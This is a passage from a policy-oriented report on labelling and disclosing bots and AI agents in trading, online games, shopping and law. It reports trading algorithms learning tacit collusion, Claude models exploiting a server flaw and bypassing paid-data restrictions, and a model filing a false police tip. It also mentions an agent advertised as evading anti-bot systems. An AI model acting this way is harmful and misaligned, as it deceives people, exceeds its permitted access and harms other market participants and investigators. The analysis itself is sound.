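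Algorithms might also learn to collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few algorithms had better information than everyone else about an asset's value. The algorithms could not communicate. Each kept a running estimate of the profit from every order size, and usually chose the size with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another. They ended up trading less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned higher profits as a result.

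A simplified example shows why holding back pays. Suppose two algorithms know that a share priced at $100 is worth $101, and every share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent:

| Shares each algorithm buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 333 each (competition) | $100.67 | $111 |
| 250 each (collusion) | $100.50 | $125 |
| 375 and 250 (one cheats) | $100.63 | $141 and $94 |

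Cheating earns an algorithm an extra $16 once. If the other algorithm responds by competing from then on, the cheater loses $14 per round, so two rounds of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Other investors lose too, because the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that algorithms could learn this kind of retaliation when prices revealed enough about what the others were doing. When random trading by other investors hid this, the algorithms still avoided trading aggressively, but for a different reason. After an aggressive order lost a lot of money through bad luck, an algorithm would avoid such orders and never learn that they were usually profitable. Because all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all became too cautious, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity". The study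 shows that such collusion is possible, but the simulated market was much simpler and more stable than a real one, so it doesn't show that collusion is common.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. It also worried that models could learn to profit from market stress and then help cause it. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that AI agents might exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that the agents' reasoning could be hard to trace.

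Under ESMA's 2026 briefing, a firm is responsible for controlling its algorithms, but it has not necessarily broken the law if one of them learns to manipulate a market. European and British rules can treat misleading orders as manipulation even if nobody meant to mislead. The American ban on spoofing requires intent, but a separate rule, which the CFTC also applied to JPMorgan, covers reckless deception. A firm that saw its program spoofing in tests and used it anyway would be easier to pursue under that rule than one that had no warning.

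Collusion without communication is harder to prosecute. The orders are real, so they need not mislead anyone, and American competition law generally requires an agreement. A regulator could test for retaliation by running copies of two firms' algorithms in a simulated market, making one trade aggressively and watching how the other responds. The test would miss algorithms that had each become too cautious through bad luck, since neither is reacting to the other. It would also require access to the trained models, and trading firms strongly resisted giving the CFTC even their source code.

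## Games that label machine players, and how people respond

Labels on trading orders mostly inform exchanges and regulators. Some game servers show the label to the opponent, who can then decide whether to play and how. This protects the opponent but can cost the labelled player money, which gives some operators a reason to hide that their players are machines.

### Marked accounts on chess servers

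Chess servers have marked computer accounts since at least 2007, when the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) published rules requiring computers to register before playing rated games. The list of players showed the letter C beside a registered computer's name. The computer's owner had to publish their username, the type of machine and the name of the engine, and had to apply again before changing the engine. Owners could not play rated games against their own computers, which would have been an easy way to gain points.

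The Internet Chess Club used the same mark as a permit and a penalty, according to its undated help page *SPEEDTRAP*. Members could ask for the mark and then use an engine openly. If the club caught someone using an engine secretly, it warned them in private and marked their account if they continued. They could then keep the mark, post an apology to have it removed, or leave with a refund.

Lichess marks machine accounts with the word BOT. The owner converts an account by sending a command, and the conversion is irreversible, according to Lichess' *Upgrade to Bot Account*. From then on, the account can play only through an API, a channel that lets a program receive the position and send back moves. The owner therefore can't play some games personally and leave others to the engine on the same account. The two kinds of account have different rights:

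| | Bot account | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Engine may choose the moves | Yes | No |
| Finding opponents | Direct challenges only | Challenges or automatic pairing |
| Rated games against people | Yes, but people gain or lose half the usual points | Yes |
| Tournaments | Only those for bots | Yes |
| Leaderboards | No | Yes |
| Play through an API | Yes | Mostly slower games |

Lichess puts people's rating points at stake in games against bots so that people will play seriously. It once rated its built-in computer opponents, but those ratings were unreliable because people had no points at stake and did not try.

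The restriction on API access protects Lichess's detection system. The site looks for engines partly by analysing moves on its server and partly by taking measurements in its client. A program that connects directly to the server avoids the client's measurements, so at first Lichess allowed only marked accounts to play that way. It later opened a second API to ordinary accounts for people using electronic chessboards or their own display software. It forbids engine help there too.

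It is unclear how much the BOT label reduced hidden engine use. Lichess announced the label before its effect could be measured, and later totals of closed accounts would be as hard to interpret as other ban totals. ICC's experience suggests that offering a label does not end the problem. Its staff had marked hundreds of accounts after investigating them and still spent hundreds of hours a month on this work.

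### A warning or a label

Britain relies on general warnings. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* include three requirements, under the heading RTS 16, for sites where customers gamble against each other:

- **16A:** If customers may face other customers' bots, or people using software assistance, the site must make this known. If its terms forbid such software, it must also explain how to report suspected use.
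- **16B:** The site must make clear whether it permits third-party software and, if so, which types. If it prohibits any, it must take measures intended to deter, prevent and detect them.
- **16C:** A site that runs its own bots against customers must display easily accessible information that clearly tells them so.

The accompanying guidance allows a site to put the warning about customers' bots in its terms and conditions or on a help page, where many people will never see it. The site should also warn customers that opponents may be able to exploit any bot they use, as Trebek did at poker. For a site's own bots, the guidance also calls for a notice on the home page.

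None of these rules requires labels on individual opponents. A site could announce on its home page that it uses bots and then seat five of them at a customer's table without identifying them. By contrast, the Internet Scrabble Club lets players choose an opponent from a list of its computer players.

Suppose a site has 1,000 players, of whom 100 are bots. A customer warned of those figures would know that each opponent has a 10% chance of being a bot. If every bot were labeled, the customer would also know which opponents to avoid or play differently. But if only 60 bots were labeled, 40 of the 940 unlabeled players, or about 4%, would still be bots. Customers might then trust unlabeled players more, which would make hiding more profitable.

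### What a label does to the contest

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, studied the effect of a label in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

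The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. This let them separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's play.

People cooperated with bots 46% of the time and with other people 41% of the time, averaged over games in which the partner was described as a bot and games in which the partner was described as a human. The bots were better at sustaining cooperation. But revealing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The difference was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and persisted through the game. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

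People can also cooperate less when they know an AI model is deciding on another person's behalf. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five short games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for a partner, who still received the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated 49% of the time when they knew ChatGPT was deciding and 56% when they knew a person was. ChatGPT cooperated every time, but participants received no feedback that could have shown them this.

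Some participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was making the decisions. They behaved much like participants who knew they were playing a person, even though they generally expected their partners to use ChatGPT. Warning people that any opponent might be a machine may therefore have little effect on how they treat their opponents.

In a market, however, a warning may be enough to change behaviour. *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015; published in a journal in 2018) reports an experiment in which groups of six people traded an asset for 15 rounds. The asset paid an average of 24 units of experimental money per round, so it was worth 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Traders in such experiments typically bid the price well above this value before it crashes.

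Farjam and Kirchkamp compared 24 markets, all with only human traders. Participants in twelve of the markets knew this, while those in the other twelve knew only that an algorithm might be present. Price bubbles were clearly smaller in the second group, although only 13 of its 72 members thought afterwards that an algorithm had taken part. The researchers could only speculate about the reason, but these participants may have expected algorithms to be more rational and so had less hope of selling an overpriced asset to someone else. The participants were all men, most of them students at one German university. In other market experiments, announcing that robots might be present did not affect the quality of prices.

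The clearest evidence that a label costs its bearer money comes from Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. They had 2,234 people bargain online in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player's screen described the opponents as human or AI, but everyone was human and nobody knew their own label. Differences in earnings therefore could not come from machines playing differently. In groups with both labels, the results were:

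| | Shown as human | Shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer from a player shown as human, facing one opponent of each kind | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |

Players shown as AI earned about 18% less. Worse terms accounted for 71% of the gap and exclusion from deals for the rest. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, although the experiment could not rule out that this description made a modest difference. Someone who sends a labelled agent to bargain may therefore earn less because of the label. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same opponents.

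All of these participants played for small sums. People may also not cooperate less with AI everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Americans cooperated with AI agents 36% of the time and with people 49% of the time, while the rates in Japan were 41% and 42%. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found no initial bias against AI in a repeated trust game, and participants gradually came to trust it more than people.

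### Who would choose to declare

If a label costs money, an operator who cares only about profit will declare a machine only if:

value of the label's privileges + (chance of being caught hiding × loss if caught) > cost of the label

In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the label cost about 15p per round, or £154 over 1,000 rounds. If the label brings no privileges and an operator caught hiding a machine loses £500, declaring the machine pays only if the chance of being caught over those 1,000 rounds is above 31%. If the stakes were ten times higher and the penalty stayed at £500, the label would cost £1,540, and the operator would do better to hide the machine even if the venue was certain to catch it eventually.

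Operators who gain the most by hiding their bots are the least likely to declare them, unless the penalty grows with their gains. Confiscating winnings ties the penalty to those gains better than a fixed fine does. Even so, a poker bot's operator might lose nearly all their business if the bot were labeled, because the weak players who supply its profits could choose another table.

An experiment by Dvorak and colleagues provides some direct evidence of this incentive. Participants handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partners would not find out, compared with 38% when their partners would know. The difference is small, but it shows that disclosure discourages some use of AI. Participants could not choose whether to disclose, so the experiment does not show how many people would lie about using AI.

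Operators have more reason to accept a label when it brings privileges. A Lichess bot account gives a developer who wants to measure an engine's strength automated play, human opponents and a rating. Bot owners on Lichess now also hold frequent tournaments of their own, which the original announcement had ruled out. The developer has no reason to pass as human, so the label has almost no downside. Trading firms, which need access to the exchange, are in a similar position.

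These privileges are of little interest to chess cheats, who want the prizes or admiration that go to human winners. The privileges still help the site, because developers who have an honest way to test an engine have no good excuse for running it on an ordinary account.

A label can also become valuable because the machine is a better partner. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a player with 10 points exchanged messages with two candidates and could give the points to one of them. The points then tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Some candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points, compared with 11.4 for human candidates.

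Selectors in that experiment chose unlabelled bots no more often than people, although the bots' long messages made them easy to recognise in principle. In the second experiment, selectors in groups that saw labels at first chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. The labels made it easier to learn which kind of candidate returned more.

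Generosity does not always overcome the penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partners. Openly labelled agents instructed to be fair won about as much cooperation as humans. Agents that always cooperated won significantly less, as did selfish ones. The difference from the previous experiment makes sense, because a selector earns most by choosing a generous candidate, while a player whose partner always cooperates earns most by defecting.

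In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the label identified a candidate only as a bot, so all the bots shared one reputation. In a real market, a dishonest operator could exploit the trust that other people's bots had earned, and the label would then lose its value for everyone. A label that also named the operator would give each operator its own reputation to protect.

### Whether some machines should be allowed to hide

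If people cooperate more with a hidden bot, both sides may earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, which keeps prejudice from excluding a better player and so helps both the orchestra and the musicians. They argue that people might accept some deception in return for better results, not that machines deserve fair treatment.

People would have to agree to this in advance, because a bot cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing itself. Responding to the study in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt favoured a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also warned that the benefits of dealing with another person are hard to measure, and so are easily lost when pursuing efficiency.

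Hidden bots can also mislead people about each other. In Jiang and colleagues' unlabelled groups, selectors overestimated how much people would return and underestimated how much bots would. When the game lasted 18 rounds, selectors without labels increasingly kept their points instead of investing them, so the extra cooperation from concealment may not last. Concealment would protect selfish bots as well as helpful ones. The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that a well-designed agent may not need it.

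The case for hiding that a player is a machine is weakest in contests such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so cooperation creates no extra money to share.

Advance consent can work when people are free to refuse. For example, people who did not opt in to games against the StarCraft II program AlphaStar could keep playing on the same ladder. A poker customer who accepts a warning about bots in the terms and conditions could not have refused it and still played online if every other site carries the same warning.

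## Shopping and web agents, and the duty to say so

The chess site Lichess shows the word BOT beside a bot account's name. Most websites have no such label for AI agents, so a shop trying to detect one depends largely on what the agent's developer chooses to reveal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

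### What the AI Agent Index counted

The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30. These were general-purpose agents that could pursue a broad goal with little supervision and change things in the outside world, and that had either many users or a major developer. Twelve were chat programs with extra tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and thirteen automated office tasks. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from information that was public on 31 December 2025, and a colleague checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but they made substantive comments on only four entries.

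Staufer and colleagues also looked at how each agent appears to the websites it visits. Every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that gives its name and version. Anyone can change this text, so some developers also publish the IP addresses their agents use, which lets a website check the string against the address a visit comes from.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented disclosure by default | 21 |
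| Stable user-agent string and published IP addresses | 7 |
| User-agent string like Chrome's, sent from a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

The researchers did not test the agents, so they did not show that the 21 hide what they are. Some may identify themselves even though their developers never documented it. An agent may also look like Chrome for an innocent reason, because one that runs in a customer's own browser will use the customer's IP address. But the developer of another agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

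Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Developers of six agents said their crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, follow it. But agents that carry out a customer's task often ignore it. The AI company Perplexity defends this by comparing its assistant to a human one, who would not check robots.txt before visiting a shop.

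### A false tip to the police

Sometimes an agent goes undisclosed because nobody expected it to contact anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. For example, they exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassed restrictions on paid data.

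In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

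The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had what read like a witness statement and nobody to ask about it. They marked it as spam and did not investigate. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police in early October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks the model was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The model's intent matters for judging it, but would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip.

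Anthropic considered the impact of these cases minimal, and it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. The cases show that an agent can pass as a person without anyone planning it, but not how often this happens.

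### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity then declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The dispute over disclosure was therefore also about whether the assistant could use the store at all.

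Amazon had commercial reasons to want that control. It sells advertising that people see while they browse, and it has its own shopping assistant.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided, keeping Comet out of the password-protected parts of the store. By 2 April the court had suspended the injunction following an order from the Ninth Circuit appeals court, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported. At a hearing in June, one of the appeal judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

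On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how these laws apply to AI agents, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the main steps of the court's reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or an organisation. The assistant is neither, so in law it is a tool, which customers use on their own computers to reach Amazon. The customer therefore accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not, so Amazon's claims under the CFAA and Californian law would probably both fail.

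The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. People can go to prison for breaking the CFAA, and the court was concerned that Amazon's interpretation might make it a crime for customers to send an assistant to shop.

GGPoker and ESMA instead look at who made the decision. Once started, Comet picks its own way through a website, and Staufer and colleagues found that its users can't easily step in until it finishes. Under ESMA's approach to trading, a purchase would count as a machine's if Comet chose the details. This doesn't contradict the Ninth Circuit, which was considering who is legally responsible for the access. A shop that wants to know whether a machine is present needs to know whether software is making the decisions, as ESMA's test does.

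The Ninth Circuit sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove both claims with fuller evidence. The appeals court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that courts may now examine how much an AI company helps its users, and treat the company as the one acting if it helps too much. Comet relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers, which gives Amazon an argument under that approach, but it is not yet known how much help would be too much.

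The ruling decides almost nothing about disclosure. The court did not decide whether an agent may pass as an ordinary browser, because the answer would not have changed who accessed the store. It also did not require Amazon to admit agents, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with customers. But if Amazon bans agents in those terms, it still has to work out which visits came from agents, which the rejected user-agent string would have identified. It would also have to enforce the ban against customers who are trying to buy from it.

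### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design their AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

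The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission reads the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The duty covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. An interaction can consist of actions as well as words, and one exchange is enough. The article doesn't cover calls between machines if their output isn't meant to reach a person.

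A provider doesn't have to disclose an AI when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that they are dealing with one. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player game can qualify, because no other person could be playing. A customer-service chatbot doesn't qualify, since people may think its replies come from staff. The exception also doesn't apply merely because people generally know AI agents exist.

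The Commission expects AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and also on whose behalf they are acting. Article 50(1) mentions only the first requirement, so a court might not enforce the second.

Developers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When they can't, the guidelines require them to build the agent to disclose itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Such a rule would suit the Philadelphia case because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a particular form.

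A notice in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty to disclose in Article 50(1), and neither does a mark that only a computer can read. This is much stricter than Britain's guidance for poker sites, which lets them put a warning about customers' bots in their terms. The duty falls on the developer, so Article 50(1) does not require disclosure from someone who sends a ready-made agent to do their private shopping. The duty also covers free and open-source systems.

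### A poker bot, a bidding agent and a trading agent

The Commission does not discuss poker bots, but its definition of interaction seems to fit them. A bet that an opponent has to answer is an exchange of actions, and the opponent normally expects to be playing against people. A bot that learned its strategy from data would therefore probably need a label. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so WinHoldEm might not have needed a label, even though opponents would lose money to it too.

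The duty is easiest to enforce against a poker site that develops bots and runs them at its own tables, because the authorities know where to find the site. A private bot maker already ignores the poker site's ban and has little reason to obey Article 50. Papaya's invented opponents, which were only scores, might have fallen outside the article because customers had nothing to interact with.

Suppose a collector sends an AI agent to bid for a vase in an online auction. If the agent writes to the seller to ask about a crack, it has to disclose that it is an AI and that it is acting for the collector. Its duty to the rival bidders is less clear. Its bids prompt them to respond, but the auction site shows them only a new price and perhaps a bidder number. A developer who wanted to tell them might find that the bidding form has no field for it, in which case the auction site would first have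 to add one, as CME did for automated orders.

Naming the collector creates another problem, because bidders often stay anonymous so that rivals and sellers can't guess how much they will pay. The auction site could keep the name on record and tell rivals and sellers only that an agent is bidding, but the Commission does not say whether this would be enough.

A trading agent that places orders in an anonymous order book probably has no duty to tell the trader on the other side that it is an AI. If the same agent negotiated a bond price by message with a dealer at a bank, it would have to tell the dealer. Either way, it has to be open with its own user, including when it asks for authorisation and reports what it has done.

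Article 50 was written to stop people being misled by machines they deal with, and it gives much less protection to people who compete with those machines. For example, an agent that competes with fans for concert tickets probably doesn't have to disclose anything, because it deals with an automated checkout and never interacts with the fans who miss out.

### California's bot law

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or nearly all of the actions or posts are not the result of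 a person.

Each of the law's conditions excludes some of the agents in this section. A poker bot deceives its opponents to win their chips, which is not obviously a purchase or sale. The law also covers only websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, and few poker sites are that large. A bidding agent can stay silent about being an AI without deceiving anyone about the vase. The Philadelphia tip would fall outside the law even if it had gone to a Californian police force, because it had nothing to do with a sale or a vote.

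The need to prove intent matters most for general agents, because a company could honestly say that it never meant its agent to pass as human. That would be a strong defence under California's 2019 law, but not under the EU's Article 50, which concerns how the developer designed the system. California has since moved closer to the European approach for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, their operators have had to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it was human.

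### Signed web requests

A law can require disclosure, but a website still needs a way to tell a genuine disclosure from a false one. Anyone can copy another agent's user-agent string. A digital signature is much harder to fake, and it works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software takes details such as the website's address, the current time and an expiry time, and uses the private key to compute a signature from them.
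3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a pointer to the public key.
4. The website uses the public key to check that the signature matches the details.
5. The website admits the agent, limits what it can do or turns it away.

A thief who copies the signature gains little, because it expires quickly and works for only one website. A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's private key signed the request, but not which customer sent the agent or whether the customer approved the purchase. A request without a signature could come from a person or from an agent whose operator prefers not to sign.

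The format is already an internet standard, but ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the Index's 30 agents using it at the end of 2025. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, supports agents signed in this format, and in October 2025 Visa announced a scheme for shopping agents that uses the same kind of signature.

Signing suits ChatGPT Agent because it runs on OpenAI's computers, where the private key can stay. An agent like Comet runs on the customer's computer, and the customer might extract a key stored there and use it to sign requests from a different bot. The developer could instead sign each request on its own server, but this would slow the agent down and might show the developer every page the customer visits. The developer could also rely on hardware attestation, which has the limits already described.

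The main objection is that signatures would give large companies more power. A shop could use them to reject every agent except its own, as Perplexity had reason to fear. If websites let Cloudflare or Visa decide which operators are trustworthy, those companies could effectively decide who may offer an agent. A student who writes an agent to compare train fares can create a key in seconds but may never get onto an approved list. Police forces and tax offices would have a stronger case for asking for signatures than a shop that wants to keep out a competitor. If the Philadelphia form had required a signature, the police could have traced the false tip to Anthropic the same night.

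### Identifiers tied to a responsible person

An operator's signature identifies a company, which may have millions of customers. To learn who is responsible for a particular purchase, a shop needs a link from the agent to a person. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed creating that link by extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

Suppose someone wants an agent to buy a coffee grinder. A bank or government office has already checked her identity and put a digital credential on her phone. She signs a short permission that names the agent and lets it spend up to $80 before Friday. The agent shows this permission to the shop with its request. The shop checks that the signatures are valid, that the price is under $80 and that she has not cancelled the permission. The shop doesn't need to know her name. It can keep a reference number, which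 the bank will match to her only if there is a dispute.

This proves that someone with a verified identity authorised the agent and set its limits. It is close to the responsibility that member firms already bear on financial exchanges, and it would give each operator a reputation to protect.

For consumer agents, the system is still mostly a proposal. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold credentials for AI agents, but doesn't require it. EU countries must offer their citizens a wallet by the end of 2026, but that deadline concerns people's own documents. A shop would also still need software that can process an agent's permission.

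The obvious way around this is to rent credentials from real people. The Siberian bot group paid people to open poker accounts, and an operator could pay them to sign permissions too. Anyone who rented out a credential would at least be answerable for what the bot did, which might make recruits more expensive. But the recruits may be poor people who don't understand the risk, while the operator who took the profit stays hidden.

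The permissions would also create a record of what people ask their agents to do. Separate reference numbers for each shop would make it harder for shops to combine their records, but the office that issued the credential might still see where its holder used it, unless the system prevented this. People without a passport or a recent phone could lose access to agents just as agents become a normal way to book a doctor's appointment.

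### Credentials that show a person is involved

The other approach is to label the people. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed **personhood credentials**, which let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person who does not already have one of its credentials. It then gives the applicant's phone a secret. When the person joins a website, the phone computes a pseudonym:

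pseudonym = hash(secret followed by the website's name)

The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid secret without revealing the secret. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one website, so the site can limit everyone to a single account. Their pseudonym is different on every other website, so sites can't use it to link their records.

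A poker site would benefit mainly from the limit of one account per person. The analyst who studied QQPK counted about 12,000 bot accounts. Under that limit, whoever ran them would have needed credentials from about 12,000 people. If each credential rented for $50, a made-up price, that would have cost about $600,000 upfront.

But the credential doesn't prove that the person is choosing the bets, or even that they are in the room. A site could ask for a fresh fingerprint or face scan on the phone every hour, but this would show only that the person is there, which Golle and Ducheneaut called human presence, and not that they are the one playing.

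The largest attempt so far is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. It photographs people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. By 2025 it had verified more than 10 million people, a large number for a new identity system but a tiny share of internet users. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there in March 2024, partly over concerns about minors and about whether people could withdraw their consent. Iris scans are also unusually sensitive because people can't change their irises after a leak.

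A government issuer could use passports instead, but it might refuse credentials to refugees or political opponents. If large websites all accepted the same few issuers, a refusal would shut a person out of much of the internet. Several competing issuers would reduce that danger, but someone could then collect a credential from each and open several accounts.

The credential would also make a false accusation more harmful. If a poker site wrongly bans a player today, the player can sometimes open a new account, as a bot operator can. With a permanent pseudonym, the site would recognise both of them for life. Bans would be far more effective against bot operators, but a wrongly banned player could return only through an appeal.
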